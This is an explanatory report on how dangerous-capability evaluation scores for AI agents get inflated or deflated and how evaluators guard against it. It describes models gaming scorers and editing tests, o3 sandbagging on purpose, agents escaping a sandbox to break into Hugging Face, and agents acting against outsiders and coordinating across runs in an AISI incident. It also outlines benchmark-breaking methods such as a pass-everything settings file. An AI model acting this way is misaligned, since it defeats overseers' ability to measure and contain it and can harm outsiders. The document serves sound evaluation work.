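# Inflated and Deflated Scores in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations of AI

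## What dangerous-capability evaluations decide and how their scores go wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do something that could cause severe harm. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these tests, mostly before a model's release, to inform decisions about who may use it and with what safeguards. The tests measure what a model can do, not whether it would misbehave of its own accord. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous, since it may obey a criminal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, measures danger by how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm, compared with the tools that actor already has.

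Dangerous-capability evaluations focus mostly on three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks all three and calls the last "AI self-improvement". In biology, OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of each stage in making a weapon, including troubleshooting laboratory work. Cyber evaluations ask the model to break into software, and evaluations of automated research give it engineering and machine-learning tasks.

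Tests can resemble the actual harm more closely in some fields than in others. A cyberattack happens inside computers, so a test can be a small attack. Biological harm also requires materials and physical work, so a test on a computer is further from it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. However, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether participants finished the multi-stage work. Most of the documented cases of misleading scores come from cyber and software tasks, where a model with a command line has many ways to get a passing score.

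### From a score to a decision

Developers connect scores to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance by a developer or a rule, at which stronger safeguards or limits on release apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent testing organisation METR, compares twelve developers' policies of this type. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI has two thresholds: "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires them during development.

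OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study. Senior management makes the final decision.

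OpenAI's model Astra followed this path in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity and had paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) followed on 1 September with more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers had leaked to the model, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser. OpenAI then declared the Critical threshold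 met, relying on the new test and the expert-led tests much more than on the perfect score. It released the model two days later with strengthened protections, as *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) records.

Often the evidence never becomes that clear. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology: its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

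### What happens in a run

Older tests asked a model a question and graded its answer. The harder evaluations now test an agent, which is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. The software that gives the model its tools, instructions and budget is called a scaffold or harness.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a run into inputs, a loop and outputs. The inputs are the task's instructions, the scaffold's settings and any standing instructions from the model's provider. In the loop, the model writes reasoning and calls a tool, the scaffold executes the call and returns the result or an error message, and the model selects its next step. The loop may run for a few steps or for thousands, and it stops when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time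 or money. A scorer (or grader), which may be a program, another model or a person, then determines whether the run passed. The transcript is the log of the whole run, including the instructions, the model's text and reasoning, and the tool calls and their results.

The headline result is usually only the share of runs that passed. It reduces a run of thousands of steps to a pass or a fail and omits how the agent reached that outcome.

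### One task and its misleading scores

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a web server. The evaluator borrows a capture-the-flag task from an old hacking competition. A player passes this kind of task by finding and submitting a long secret string, called the flag. Here, an invoice server fails to check which file a visitor asks for, so a carefully built request can retrieve a private file containing the flag. Another request can use the same flaw to trap the server in an endless loop. The model gets a command line on a neighbouring machine, a copy of the server's code, and a budget of two million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The scorer passes a run if the model submits the flag or the server stops answering, because the evaluator assumes that either event proves the model exploited the flaw.

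In the run the evaluator has in mind, the agent reads the code, notices the missing check, builds the request and submits the flag.

In another run, the evaluator has left the internet connection open so that the agent can install software, and the agent uses it to find a competitor's write-up and copy out the flag. This is solution contamination, in which the model finds the answer during the run, either online or in a file left in the environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts in 2025 and found that GPT-5 had solved hacking challenges this way three times and the earlier model o3 once. Its agents had also found a flag in a configuration file that someone had included by accident. In training contamination, the test questions or answers were in the model's training data. This is harder to see, because a model that remembers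 the solution may take the same steps as one that works it out.

An agent can also ignore the flaw it is meant to exploit and flood the server with random data until it stops responding. The scorer detects a dead server and records a pass. Satisfying the scorer without doing the intended task is called grader gaming. CAISI caught GPT-4o doing this on a CVE-Bench task that called for a specially built request. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that such passes made up 4.8% of all runs on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, compared with 0.3% for looked-up answers on the hacking challenges. They give both figures as lower bounds.

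A shortcut is any way of passing a task without using the ability the task was meant to test. Many sources call this "cheating", whether or not they mean to imply that the model intended to cheat. The model's intent makes no difference to the measurement. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that what matters is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood about the rules.

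The remaining runs all end without a pass, but for different reasons. One agent replies that it will not help attack a server. Another stops working without giving a reason, which Kirgis and colleagues class as a soft refusal. An attacker might get around a model's refusals, so evaluators prefer to test a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. In another run, the server never started, so no agent could have passed.

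One agent finds the flaw but runs out of tokens with the request half built. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which the performance of cyber agents kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens they used, across orders of magnitude. Token budget is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, which also includes prompts, tools and extra training. An evaluator who does too little elicitation is in effect testing a weaker model. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, good elicitation can improve results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

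Finally, the agent may search in the wrong files because it has decided to fail. Deliberately performing below one's ability on a test is called sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues reproduce a case in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer wrongly. If o3 had not written down its plan, the run would have looked like ignorance of physics.

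### Keeping the books

Suppose the evaluator runs the invoice task twenty times and, by some luck, learns what really happened in each run.

| What happened | Runs | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exploited the flaw | 4 | Pass |
| Agent copied the flag from the internet | 2 | Pass |
| Agent flooded the server | 1 | Pass |
| Agent tried fully, with enough budget, and could not do it | 5 | Fail |
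| Agent refused | 3 | Fail |
| Server did not start | 2 | Fail |
| Budget ran out | 2 | Fail |
| Agent held back on purpose | 1 | Fail |

Two lines of accounting cover every case:

observed pass rate = clean passes + shortcut passes (each as a share of all runs)

failures = true inability + refusals + broken tasks + too small a budget + sandbagging

The agent passed 7 of 20 runs, an observed rate of 35%. Three of those passes used shortcuts and eight of the failures were needless, so eleven runs didn't properly test the agent's ability. Counting only the clean passes gives 20%. If the agent would have succeeded in all eleven untested runs, the true rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Leaving those runs out gives 4 out of 9, about 44%, which is right only if the untested runs resemble the others. The reported 35% is therefore within a range from 20% to 75%, and there is no particular reason to treat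 it as the best estimate. The errors don't cancel either, and the split between three runs that raised the score and eight that lowered it is specific to this example.

Passes and failures also differ in how strong they are as evidence. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. A model with the ability would pass only 30% of the time because of refusals and cut-off runs, and a model without it would pass 5% of the time by using shortcuts. One pass then raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 86%, while one failure lowers it only to 42%. If reading the transcript rules out a shortcut, the pass becomes close to proof, because an agent cannot exploit a flaw it does not know how to exploit, and a long random flag is nearly impossible to guess. CAISI found that every model it checked had tried guessing flags, and none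 had ever succeeded. If incapable models passed by shortcuts as often as capable models passed legitimately, a pass would provide no information about ability.

Repeating a test does not necessarily correct a misleading failure, because a model that refuses a task by policy may refuse it a hundred times. When the passes are clean, a pass rate that would be poor for an office assistant may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one success if they can see whether an attack worked. At a 20% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

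A shortcut can also reveal an ability that the task was not designed to test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. Although those runs were worthless as answers to the evaluation's tasks, they were alarming evidence of the models' hacking ability.

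### What each error costs

A deflated score can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, if automated test results stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action, so a low score can also stop the testing that might have revealed the error. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Because attackers keep improving their prompts and tools after release, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it.

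The harm from an inflated score is less visible, but the Astra case gives an idea of its size. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to research from tighter security, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. The Hugging Face break-in caused part of this. OpenAI also warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. These measures may be justified for a model that really is dangerous. But if the score had come from copied flags, defenders would have lost a useful tool for nothing, and might have spent months preparing for attacks that the model could not carry out.

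False alarms would also reduce credibility. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its uncertainty about the results made the case weak. If a warning later turned out to rest on a shortcut, the next warning would presumably be even less persuasive.

For a single release decision near a threshold, a deflated score is usually a worse error than an inflated one, because it can allow an irreversible catastrophe, while an inflated score causes a recoverable delay. Low scores therefore warrant caution, but high scores still need auditing, because an evaluator who tolerates inflation can't tell whether a model has really crossed the threshold.

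### The 50% time horizon

Pass rates on different tests do not share a scale, so the testing organisation METR measures difficulty in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model is estimated to have a 50% chance of completing. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the figure does not measure how long the AI runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who set the times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take about two hours for a new contractor rather than for someone who already knows the code.

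To find the horizon, METR has skilled people attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where nobody finished. The agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with the probability of success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. METR (2026) gives the curve in this form:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

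Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are even for any slope. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a half-hour task has odds of four to one, or 80%, and an eight-hour task has odds of one to four, or 20%. The 80% time horizon is then half an hour. With a shallower slope, β = 0.5, it drops to seven and a half minutes, while the 50% horizon stays at two hours. Success rates on individual tasks don't follow the curve closely. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

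Scoring errors affect this curve in ways that are easy to misjudge. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This change only improved the model's record, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A needless failure on an easy task can therefore raise the headline 50% horizon even though it lowers the pass rate.

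METR's suite of about 230 tasks has few long ones and none longer than 30 hours, so a few runs can change the estimate for a strong model substantially. The confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The strongest models now reach that range, where the treatment of shortcuts can affect the estimate more than any other factor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success.

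## Keeping the answers out of the model's reach

Evaluators like to build tasks from old hacking competitions and past software flaws because such tasks are realistic and known to be solvable. But the solutions are often public, so a model may have seen them in training or may find them during the run, through the internet, the files in the test environment or the scaffold. Closing one of these routes leaves the others open. CAISI points out that an agent with internet access can look up the answer to a task newer than the model itself, even though that answer could not have been in its training data.

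### What the model remembers from training

A model may remember the flag from a public write-up, finished attack code, or only the general technique. Remembering the flag or the code spoils the measurement, but remembering the technique mostly doesn't, because human hackers also work largely from techniques they have read about.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) was designed to deny credit for code the agent had memorized. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then tries to progress through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice inside the engine. To test whether the agent can read memory, for example, the scorer writes a new random number there, runs the agent's code and checks whether the result matches.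 It does this three times, rearranging the memory each time, so attack code that relies on a fixed address fails.

Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with pasted addresses, and none earned credit. Many of the addresses were guesses or came from the agent's own earlier attempts, so 429 is not a count of memorised answers. In the more reliable runs, agents read the patch and used familiar techniques to build an attack from it. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

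Random numbers can't stop an agent from recalling a whole method and applying it to the new numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an ExploitBench run in which Astra received the patch for a flaw catalogued in 2023 but failed to exploit that flaw. The model then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used it to run its own code. Old software is awkward test material because it still contains flaws that people found and published later, and a model that knows about them can pick whichever is easiest to exploit. An attacker facing an unpatched browser could do the same, but could also look up the published flaw without the model's help.

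A simple check for a memorised flag is to run the task with its target switched off. If the agent in the invented invoice task submits the right flag when there is no invoice server to attack, it must have got the flag from somewhere else. If it also has no internet access and the flag isn't in its files, the only remaining source is training data. This check doesn't detect recalled methods, because the agent can only use them on a working target. For those, the evaluator needs tasks created after the model's training data ended.

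### The fall from 100% to 39%

OpenAI made this kind of comparison for Astra with its test of 20 newer flaws, also in V8. The flaws date from June to August 2026 and became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Astra scored 39% on this test, against 100% on the public ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | How OpenAI scored it | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
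|---|---|---|---|
| Public ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Steps reached across five attempts, with full credit for running code | 100% | 78.5% |
| June–August 2026 version, 20 flaws | Rate of running code | 39% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

The 61-point gap may not be the share that Astra had memorised, because the scoring changed along with the flaws. The public test gives full credit for a flaw if one of five attempts succeeds. The newer figure appears to be an average over attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, five independent attempts would produce at least one success on about 92% of them (1 − 0.61⁵). If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the rest, five attempts would still give 39%. Under the public test's rule, Astra might therefore have scored anywhere from 39% to 92% on the new flaws, before any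 credit for partial progress, so the scoring change could account for most of the gap or none of it.

The new tasks may also be harder. They require attacks on official Chrome releases as well as on the engine alone, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not permit code execution, which would make a score of 100% impossible. The publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested made the most progress on one type of flaw in WebAssembly, a compact code format for web pages, but could not build even the first tools of an attack from flaws in V8's compiler. A new set with more compiler flaws would therefore produce lower scores even if memorisation played no part.

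An evaluator can run an older model on both sets to separate difficulty from memory. Sol's score fell by 67 to 73 points, more than Astra's. If Sol's training data had included none of the public flaws, this would suggest that harder tasks and stricter scoring explain the whole fall. But Sol is recent enough that its training data probably covered many of them too. A clean comparison needs a model whose training data ends before the public flaws became known. Such a model might be too weak to be useful, because results from a model that scores zero on both sets can't show which set is harder. When Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in May 2026, only one ever ran its own code, on a single flaw.

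Evaluators could get around this by using the lower steps of the ladder, which weaker models do reach. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and built first attack tools from 12. An evaluator could score older models on the same 16 steps for both sets of flaws and use the difference in scores to estimate how much harder the new flaws are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model with no exposure to either set of tasks scores 50% on the old tasks and 30% on the new ones. Its odds of success fall from 1 to 0.43. A newer model scores 90% on the old tasks, or odds of 9. If its odds fall by the same factor, they should be 3.9 on the new tasks, a score of 79%. If it scores only 50%, the 29-point shortfall suggests that it had memorised answers to the old tasks. The calculation assumes that the difference in difficulty affects both models' odds equally, which is a rough approximation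 at best.

It also doesn't work for a perfect score, because the odds are infinite. Astra reached 100% on the public test even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so an evaluator would have to restrict it further, perhaps by counting only single attempts or allowing fewer steps, until its score fell below 100%.

To make the tasks comparable, the evaluator would also pair each new flaw with an old one of the same type and severity, test both with the same defences switched on, and score them by the same rule. Experts who haven't seen the results could check the pairs. Even then, 20 flaws is a small sample, and a different 20 could easily move the score by 20 points in either direction.

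OpenAI's new set is better for comparing models than for comparing tests. Astra and Sol were tested on the same 20 flaws, and Astra's rate was more than three times the higher of Sol's two figures. Memorised solutions to those flaws can't explain that lead. Fresh tasks soon lose this advantage, however, because patches and write-ups become public and the next model may train on them.

### Looking the answer up

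The cases CAISI found on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions, show how little effort a look-up takes. In one run, GPT-5 used its command line to download walkthroughs, searched them for the letters the flag began with, and submitted the match. CAISI found three look-ups by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the other models it checked, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. It had run some models more times than others, so the counts don't show which models look up answers most often. But GPT-5 and o3 were among the newer and more capable models in the logs, so internet access that didn't inflate the scores of one generation of models may inflate those of the next.

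Coding tasks can also leak their answers. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bugs from open-source software, and later versions of that software contain the fixes. CAISI left internet access on so that agents could install the packages they needed. On two of 498 tasks, o3 read a later version of the code it was supposed to repair, either on GitHub or by installing the newest release and opening its files. Hamin and Edelman estimate that such look-ups occur in at least 0.1% of logs.

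The prompts were part of the problem. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's Cybench prompt never told agents not to search for flags or walkthroughs. CAISI's CVE-Bench prompt was too strict and banned agents from looking up any further details of the vulnerability, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code. The new version allows agents to use the source code but not published analyses or attack code. Clear rules won't stop every agent from cheating, but they make it easier to judge what counts as a violation. CAISI also found that the rewritten prompts led to fewer false alarms when it searched its transcripts for cheating.

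### Files, names and scaffolds

Disconnecting the machine doesn't help if the answer is already on it, as with the Cybench flag that CAISI's agents found in a configuration file. A less obvious source is the record of changes that software projects usually keep in a system called git. An evaluator may set the code back to the day before a repair but leave the record of later changes in place. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching this record for later versions of the code. In CAISI's own runs, Claude Opus 4 opened later changes, including one to a test related to the bug it was assigned, but never the official fix.

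The remedy is to delete every commit after the starting point and check that no other branch or tag still leads to them. Some tasks include the patch on purpose. ExploitBench gives the agent the history up to and including the patch, because it simulates an attacker who studies a published patch. Many of these patches come with a test that triggers the flaw, which makes the lowest steps of the ladder easy, so Lee and Brumley base their main findings on the higher steps.

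In *Recall, not reasoning*, a post for the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) traces inflated scores on a security benchmark both to files left in the agents' workspace and to patches the models recalled from memory.

The name of a setting can give away part of the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of Astra worked out that exactly one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". The finished model still scored 0%, so the hint did not inflate the reported result. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of this leak.

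The scaffold is easy to overlook because it is not part of the task. One scaffold for USACO, a benchmark of 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, supplied the model with full solutions to 107 of them. A model that could only copy would have scored up to 35%. Searching the agent's actions would not have revealed this, since the agent did not have to do anything improper to get the solutions. The evaluator has to inspect the complete text the scaffold sends to the model.

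Before the first run, the evaluator can catch most of these leaks by searching every file, setting and prompt that the agent will receive for the flag and for distinctive lines of the reference solution. This search would miss names such as "single_true". To catch those, the evaluator can give an agent a trial run with instructions to find the answer without solving the task. The evaluator can also run a weak model. If it solves problems far beyond its usual level, something is probably leaking.

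### Whether to leave the internet on

A real attacker has the internet, so a test without it may understate what the attacker could do with the model. CAISI found that its agents used internet access mostly to install software. On cyber tasks, they also read documentation and consulted FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers useful for breaking weak encryption. If evaluators remove internet access without replacing these resources, some agents will fail tasks they could have solved with the right tools.

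CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, while its cyber tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites. This difference makes sense because the package service may offer the repaired version of the software used in a coding test, as happened with o3. A model with access to the service could then download the answer. The service is less likely to have a walkthrough for a cyber test.

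Evaluators now have reason to take tests offline to contain agents, as well as to stop them from looking up answers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI tested Astra on an updated version that blocks package installation and stays offline throughout each run, to limit cheating and leave fewer ways out of the test environment.

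A similar incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 involved no escape, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge by seven models. In 10 of them, agents went beyond the permitted scope and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing unusual traffic and found no resulting harm to outsiders.

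Several faults in the test contributed. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. But agents went out of scope even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing the prompts would not have been enough.

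The incident also showed that agents with an open connection can get help from earlier runs as well as from published walkthroughs. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. When this happens, the runs are no longer independent, and a high pass rate may partly reflect work that earlier agents left behind.

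AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access case by case and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. For most tasks, the better default is an offline machine with local copies of the packages and documentation an agent would reasonably need. If evaluators suspect that being offline holds the model back, they can run the same tasks with a filtered connection and read the transcripts of any new passes to see whether the agent used the connection to consult documentation or to find the answer.

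The case for web access is strongest when no answer exists to look up. OpenAI gave Astra web access while experts supervised its search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. This access still puts outsiders at risk, so it needs live supervision even when contamination is not a concern.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
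|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Memorised and published solutions | Leaks in files or the scaffold | Expensive to build; outsiders can't easily check them |
| List of approved sites | Look-ups elsewhere | Memory, local files, and answers on approved sites | Upkeep; may block legitimate tools |
| New flag for each run | Copied flags | Copied methods | Some extra engineering |
| Marker strings | Nothing directly; they help reveal copying | Copies without the marker | Very little |

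Generating a new flag for each run takes little effort and should be standard wherever a task uses flags. It would have made the flags that GPT-5 found online useless, although the walkthroughs would still have explained how to get the real ones. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) generates its flags this way. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. Agents often found a different flaw that was easier to exploit, so the other 90 were mostly not leaked answers. A random flag therefore shows that the agent broke in, but the evaluator still has to find out how it did so.

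A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random string that the benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for it and discard the files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the model has almost certainly trained on some of those files. A model that can't complete it may still have seen the solution, because a competitor's write-up may give the whole solution without the marker, and a model may learn from a file without memorising the string. Evaluators can use the same idea during a run by placing a false flag in a file that the agent has no legitimate reason to open. If the agent submits that flag, they know it opened the file.

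Private tasks offer broader protection than the other measures, and models can still score high on them. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 19 privately developed programs. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88% of the tasks in a single attempt and Sol solved 56%. This result is better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score on ExploitBench, though the two benchmarks test different skills. Tasks become less private with use, because an outside evaluator who tests a model through its developer's service has to send the tasks to that developer.

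An evaluator can also set a task to which nobody has the answer. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench consists of 22 challenges in which all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. AISI went further with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers tried to make secure. They left no deliberate way in, so there was no prepared solution for a model to recall, look up or find in a file. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards off.

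When a model fails a task that has no known solution, the evaluator can't tell whether the task was too hard for the model or impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in ExploitGym. Many of its tasks have no complete public solution, which makes leaks less likely, but some of the flaws may not be exploitable at all. These tasks are therefore much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one.

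## Checking the scorer and the environment before the run

A scorer checks for a visible result, such as a submitted flag, a crashed server or a set of passing tests, and the evaluator takes that result as proof of an ability. The score is too high if an agent gets the result without the ability, and too low if the scorer rejects a capable agent's correct work. The environment can also distort the score by making the task impossible or giving the agent a head start. Evaluators can find many of these faults before the first run, mostly by trying to break their own test.

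### How a crashed server counted as a successful attack

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit a web application flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. For each task, the evaluator chooses an effect that exploiting the flaw would cause, such as a new file on the server or a server crash that stops it responding. The scorer checks the server continuously and records a pass as soon as the effect appears, however the agent caused it.

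GPT-4o passed by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding. The task was to use a named flaw to trap the server in an endless loop, but CAISI's scorer checked only whether the server was unresponsive.

At least five models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, earned false passes on CAISI's 15 tasks. These passes make up 4.8% of runs in NIST's summary. Several of the models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, so repairing a few tasks would probably have removed many of the false passes.

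One possible fix is to repeat the agent's attack on a copy of the server without the named flaw. An attack that depends on the flaw should fail there, while a flood of traffic would still bring the server down.

CVE-Bench's developers found similar faults in the public version. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes tasks in which the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether that server had received a request. In trial runs, an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been hard for it, and the developers found it was contacting the server directly. They changed the server to accept requests only from the web application. The change affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

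In nine other tasks, the agent had to extract data by inserting commands into a database query. The scorer checked the database's log for a pause command, but an agent could pass this check by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. Agents must now retrieve data from a specific column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5% after this change. Some of the fall may come from agents that got the pause command to run but could not extract the data. These agents had also failed the task, though they had more skill than the shortcut required. Zhu and colleagues also corrected two tasks in which a failed login had counted as a success.

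### Attacking the benchmark in advance

In June 2025, METR reported that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had altered tests and scoring code without being told to cheat, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). One technique was to replace parts of the scoring program while it was running. CAISI later found models editing the test files on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, but the edits did not raise their scores because the scorer restores the original files before grading.

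SWE-bench restores the files that belong to the official tests, but an agent can still add new ones. Wang and colleagues showed that a nine-line settings file, which the test program loads automatically, can change every result to a pass. This is possible because the scorer relies on results from a machine that the agent controls.

The same researchers built BenchJack, a tool that finds such faults automatically. It reads the benchmark's code to map where the scorer relies on anything the agent can change. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw, including answers the agent can access, scorers that run the agent's code, and scorers that share an environment with the agent. Finally, it builds an attack and runs it on the benchmark to see how it scores. The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model in a real run.

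BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task, and it listed 219 flaws. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from a few benchmark-wide flaws, and many of the single-task flaws barely changed the result. An evaluator with little time should therefore start by checking whether the agent can change anything the scorer relies on.

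These scores measure how far an agent could cheat rather than how often agents do. BenchJack could pass almost every task on SWE-bench Verified by exploiting its flaws, but NIST found grader gaming in only 0.2% of its logs from that benchmark, which is again a lower bound. Still, BenchJack runs on Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, so the models under test may be able to find the same flaws.

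Wang and colleagues then used another coding agent to repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. Some of the others, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, remained highly exploitable. Patches do little when the agent and the scorer share an environment, and such a benchmark needs to be redesigned so that the agent can't reach the scorer.

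A result of zero means BenchJack found no further attack. Claude Code was both the attacker and the repairer in these experiments, so a different attacker might still succeed.

### How much a shortcut adds to the score

Finding a loophole doesn't tell the evaluator how much it inflates the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, measure this with an inflation gap:

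G = exploit score − intended score

The exploit score is what the agent gets through the shortcut, and the intended score is what it gets on the same task without it. To find the intended score, the evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again, or rescore the old submission with a repaired scorer. Shao and colleagues report G for five cases, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Case | How the shortcut worked | G |
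|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The scorer gave an empty submission full marks | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, scoring | The agent used a loophole in the scoring process | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | The scorer's feedback gave away too much | 0.835 |
| Cause-and-effect test | The order of the variables revealed which caused which | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent found and copied the source paper | 0.447 |

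These are chosen cases, so averaging them would not give a typical rate of inflation. Shao and colleagues could calculate G only where they had a fair comparison. The two EdgeBench figures come from that benchmark's developers, and Shao and colleagues built the cause-and-effect test to study this type of fault.

The effect on a whole benchmark also depends on how often agents use the shortcut:

inflation of the average score = share of runs that used the shortcut × average G in those runs

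A CVE-Bench run scores either 0 or 1, so the 4.8% of runs that CAISI caught added at most 4.8 percentage points to the pass rate. If half of those agents could have exploited the named flaw anyway, the inflation was 2.4 points. A shortcut with a small G can inflate a score more than a rarer one with a larger G. Frontier Science has the smallest gap of the five, but Shao and colleagues found evidence of a misleading score in 67% of the passing runs they checked.

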